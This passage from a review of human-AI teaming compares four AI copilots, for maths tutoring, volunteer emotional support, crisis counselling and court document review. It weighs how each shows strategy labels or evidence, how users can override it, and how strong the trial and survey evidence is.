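Tutor CoPilot comes closer to the refund desk's strategy labels. It helps tutors who teach maths to schoolchildren by text chat. A tutor presses a button to get three replies written by GPT-4, each based on a different teaching strategy. She can edit a reply, ask for a new version, or open a menu of seven more strategies, such as giving a worked example or simplifying the question. If she picks another strategy, the tool writes a new reply, so she can override its choice of strategy.

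However, the strategies are either default settings or the tutor's choices from the menu, so a label shows the strategy the model was told to use, not one it chose. A refund desk could do the same by having the model always draft a partial refund, a request for evidence and a refusal, and letting the reviewer pick. She wouldn't have to wonder why the model chose a partial refund, but she would have to read three drafts.

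*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils in a school district in the southern United States, run over about seven weeks in spring 2024. The researchers randomly chose which tutors got the tool. Their main measure was the exit ticket, a short test that pupils take without the tutor's help at the end of a lesson and must pass before moving on to the next one.

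Pupils passed the exit ticket in 66 percent of sessions when their tutor had the tool and in 62 percent when the tutor didn't. The gain was slightly smaller, 3.7 percentage points, in an analysis that adjusted for lasting differences between tutors and between pupils.

The pass rate rose most among pupils of the lowest-rated third of tutors, from 56 to 65 percent. The paper emphasises this result, but the evidence that weaker tutors benefit more is less firm than the evidence of an overall gain. In the underlying analysis, the effect was 5.9 points larger for the lowest-rated third than for the highest-rated third, with a standard error of 3.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

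Tutors used the tool in only about 30 percent of the sessions where it was available. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 points, which is roughly the 4-point gain divided by that share. This assumes that having the tool made no difference in sessions where tutors didn't use it. But tutors who got the tool also had extra training, which may have changed how they taught in those sessions. The researchers think any such effect was small because all tutors had already learned similar material.

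To see whether tutors taught differently, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise seven strategies and ran them on 241,005 of the tutors' messages. With the tool, the odds that a message asked the pupil to explain their thinking were 10 percent higher, and the odds that it gave generic encouragement were 9 percent lower. These changes are small in absolute terms. About 3 percent of messages asked for an explanation, so the increase is roughly three more in every thousand. Tutors also gave away the answer slightly less often, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

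These shifts might explain the gain in learning, but so might clearer wording or better hints. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that randomly chosen teaching decisions made GPT-4's replies to pupils worse, which suggests that the choice of strategy can matter. But the trial can't isolate the effect of strategy, because tutors had either the whole tool or none of it. The usage data also count pressing the button and choosing a new strategy as the same kind of click, so they can't show how often tutors overrode a strategy or whether doing so helped.

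The tool improved a measured result without making people noticeably more satisfied, so surveys alone would have missed the benefit. Pupils in both groups rated their sessions at about 4.8 out of 5, and tutors in both groups rated their own skill at helping pupils fix mistakes at about 3.8 out of 4.

The exit ticket is still a narrow measure. The researchers originally planned to use end-of-year maths scores as their main outcome, but found no significant effect on those scores. The trial was a poor test of longer-term learning, because pupils often switched between tutors with and without the tool and most had little exposure to it. Based on the link between exit tickets and test scores in an earlier year, the researchers estimate that a full year with the tool would raise maths scores by 0.024 standard deviations, and that confirming such a small effect would take about 16,000 pupils.

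The researchers also had to speed up the tool before the trial. In the first pilot, it took more than 30 seconds to respond, which frustrated tutors.

### Suggested strategies for volunteer counsellors

*Helping the Helper* (Hsu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool called CARE for 7 Cups, an online service where volunteers chat with people who want emotional support. CARE is meant for practice chats rather than real ones. A panel above the text box shows up to three strategies, such as "open question" or "reflection", with an example reply under each. Pointing at a strategy shows a one-sentence definition, and clicking an example copies it into the text box for editing. Volunteers can also hide the panel.

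CARE chooses the strategies itself, using a separate classifier for each of eight strategies. Each classifier reads the last five messages and estimates how likely it is that its strategy should come next. Another model then writes a reply for each of the three most likely strategies. The classifiers use BERT, released in 2018, and the replies come from DialoGPT, released in 2019. The researchers avoided commercial models such as ChatGPT because sending them confidential conversations might have broken their data agreement. A current model would write much better replies, so CARE's results are better evidence about the design than about what AI can do now.

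The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 61.2 percent for closed questions to 86.7 percent for greetings. For reflection, in which the counsellor restates what the person means or feels, it was 64.8 percent. Each classifier makes a yes-or-no judgment, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what a volunteer did next. As with the emotional-support conversations discussed earlier, some predictions counted as wrong may have been equally good choices.

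Of the four teams, only Hsu and colleagues reported adherence, which they measured with an automatic classifier. It was 94.8 percent for "grounding" replies, which are brief acknowledgements, but only 64.2 percent for "reflection" replies. If the classifier was right, a volunteer who clicked on a reflection would get something else more than a third of the time.

Fifteen volunteers tried CARE in simulated chats, with a researcher playing the person seeking support. Each had one chat with CARE's panel and one without. When they could see suggestions, they clicked one before 75 of their 199 replies (38 percent). They sent 45 of those 75 suggestions unchanged. When they edited a suggestion, they usually kept nearly all of it and added to it. Their typical reply was 77 characters with CARE and 61 without, though longer replies aren't necessarily better.

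The clicks don't show how much CARE influenced the volunteers. One said they would glance at a suggestion and, if it matched what they were already going to type, click it to save time. In that case the suggestion didn't change the content of the reply. Measuring influence would require the volunteers to choose a strategy before seeing the panel, as in the procedure for computing RAIR and RSR.

The study also can't establish which volunteers CARE helps most. Thirteen of the 15 participants thought it would be more useful to people new to these chats, but the paper doesn't compare clicks by experience. All the participants had completed at least 25 conversations and had good ratings, so none was a complete beginner.

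The volunteers' comments are a reason to show the strategy as well as the reply. Twelve of the 15 liked being reminded of strategies, while ten said that CARE inspired better responses. One said that volunteers often forget the range of skills available and ask question after question. A list of strategies could similarly help a refund reviewer who has fallen into the habit of approving partial refunds. However, about half the volunteers thought the panel could disrupt their thinking.

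Nobody measured whether replies written with CARE were better. In a larger study of a different kind of help, some of the same researchers later randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with simulated patients, with or without AI feedback (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2024, *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*). Those who got feedback improved at using reflections and questions. Feedback on a counsellor's own reply may teach more than a ready-made reply, but the study didn't compare the two.

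### Whole drafts on a crisis line

The largest deployment of the four shows no labels. Since March 2025, more than 200 counsellors at a crisis line in India, which people contact through WhatsApp, have had a copilot that writes a complete message on request. They can send, edit or discard the draft. For *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 counsellors, surveyed 56 and analysed seven months of messages.

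In the survey, 98.2 percent of counsellors rated the copilot "helpful" or "extremely helpful", 80.4 percent said it made them more efficient, and 78.6 percent said it reduced their stress. Reducing stress matters in itself, because counsellors described the work as exhausting and often handled several conversations at once. But the helpfulness question was skewed toward favourable answers. Three of the five options were positive, none was neutral, and the one counsellor outside the 98.2 percent chose "somewhat helpful". The researchers also surveyed only people who had used the copilot for at least a month, which excluded anyone who quickly gave up on it. They classed a quarter of the counsellors they interviewed as former users.

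Counsellors were less enthusiastic about the copilot's help with the most serious part of the job, keeping clients physically safe. Nine of the 20 counsellors with less than six months' experience agreed that it helped them do this, compared with six of the seven with more than three years' experience. One newer counsellor said that in high-risk cases they could write a better response themselves than they would get by waiting for the copilot. The groups are small, but the difference is a reason not to assume that beginners always benefit most.

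According to the message records, counsellors substantially edited 27,778 of 94,209 messages, or 29.5 percent. The other 70.5 percent includes both drafts they sent almost unchanged and drafts they rejected, so these figures don't show how often counsellors accepted the drafts or how closely they checked them.

Pham and colleagues used a language model to classify counsellors' edits and found that counsellors removed a question from more than half of the edited messages. They cut expressions of empathy from about a third and added some to 7.5 percent. In observed live chats, some counsellors removed early questions to build rapport and let the client guide the conversation, which may be one reason for the missing questions.

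Many of these edits changed a message's strategy as well as its wording. For example, deleting the question from a message that first acknowledges a client's feelings turns it from an inquiry into simple validation. If the copilot had let counsellors choose "acknowledge, don't ask" before it wrote a draft, they might have had less to delete. Pham and colleagues worry that asking counsellors to approve complete drafts favours speed over real engagement, and they similarly propose offering separate components, such as an empathetic sentence or a safety warning. Nobody has yet compared these designs at the helpline.

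The study didn't measure whether clients felt better, stayed in the conversation or were satisfied. Pham and colleagues write that the copilot improved counselling quality on 23 measures in earlier work at the same helpline, but they give no figures or reference, so the claim adds little to the evidence for the copilot.

Clients may not share the counsellors' enthusiasm. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations at the helpline in which counsellors had no AI help. Clients suspected they were talking to an AI in 1.5 percent of these conversations, with the monthly figure rising from 0.8 percent in June 2024 to 2.6 percent in March 2025. Among the clients who suspected an AI, 21.5 percent said explicitly that they preferred a human. Some counsellors reported using the copilot less after clients questioned whether they were human. Human contact is part of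 the helpline's service in a way it may not be for a refund letter, and a counsellor's approval of a draft can't show whether the client felt that contact.

### Comparing the four systems

| System | Labels or evidence shown | Override possible | Outcome measured | Effect of labels isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | A verdict on each requirement, with quotations | Yes, the reviewer enters her own answer | Accuracy and time | No, verdicts and quotations appeared together |
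| Tutor CoPilot | Three replies based on different strategies, and a menu of others | Yes, a new strategy produces a new reply | Pupils' test results and tutors' strategies | No, tutors had the whole tool or none of it |
| CARE | Up to three strategies, each with an example reply | In part, volunteers can pick another suggestion, edit it or ignore it | Clicks, length of replies and opinions | No, strategies and replies appeared together |
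| Crisis-line copilot | None, only a complete draft | No, counsellors can only edit or discard the draft | Opinions and edits | Not applicable |

Only the Default Assistant's study compared people working with the AI to both people alone and the AI alone. Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right 88.4 percent of the time, the assistant 92.7 percent, and students using the assistant 93.7 percent. Students using the assistant beat it on six requirements and did worse on one. Worledge and colleagues note that these students' advantage over the assistant isn't statistically significant.

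Even matching the AI would be a fairly good result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments. Pham and colleagues cite it as evidence that people working with AI can do better than people alone but worse than AI alone. Unlike the participants in the used-car experiment, the law students at least matched the AI, perhaps because they could check most recommendations against a date, an amount or an address in the file. Their checklist, which made them answer each question separately, may also have helped. Both groups had the checklist, so the study can't separate these explanations.

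A comparison with AI alone would also be useful for tutoring. It would be harder to justify on a crisis line, where some clients want a human even if an AI would write better messages.

Isolating the effect of labels would take a much larger trial than Tutor CoPilot's. If the strategy menu accounts for half of the 4-point gain, pupils would pass 66 percent of exit tickets when tutors have the full tool and 64 percent when the tool offers replies without a choice of strategy. By the formula for comparing two rates, detecting this difference with 80 percent power would take about 8,900 sessions in each group, compared with about 2,000 in the trial. The true requirement would be higher than 8,900 because the same tutors and pupils appear in many sessions.

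The court assistant would be easier to test, because an answer key already exists and the screen shows the quotations separately. Its researchers could add a third group that sees the same recommendations without the quotations, and a fourth that sees quotations without a recommendation. If the fourth group did as well as students with the full assistant, the court could drop the recommendations and avoid some of the overreliance.
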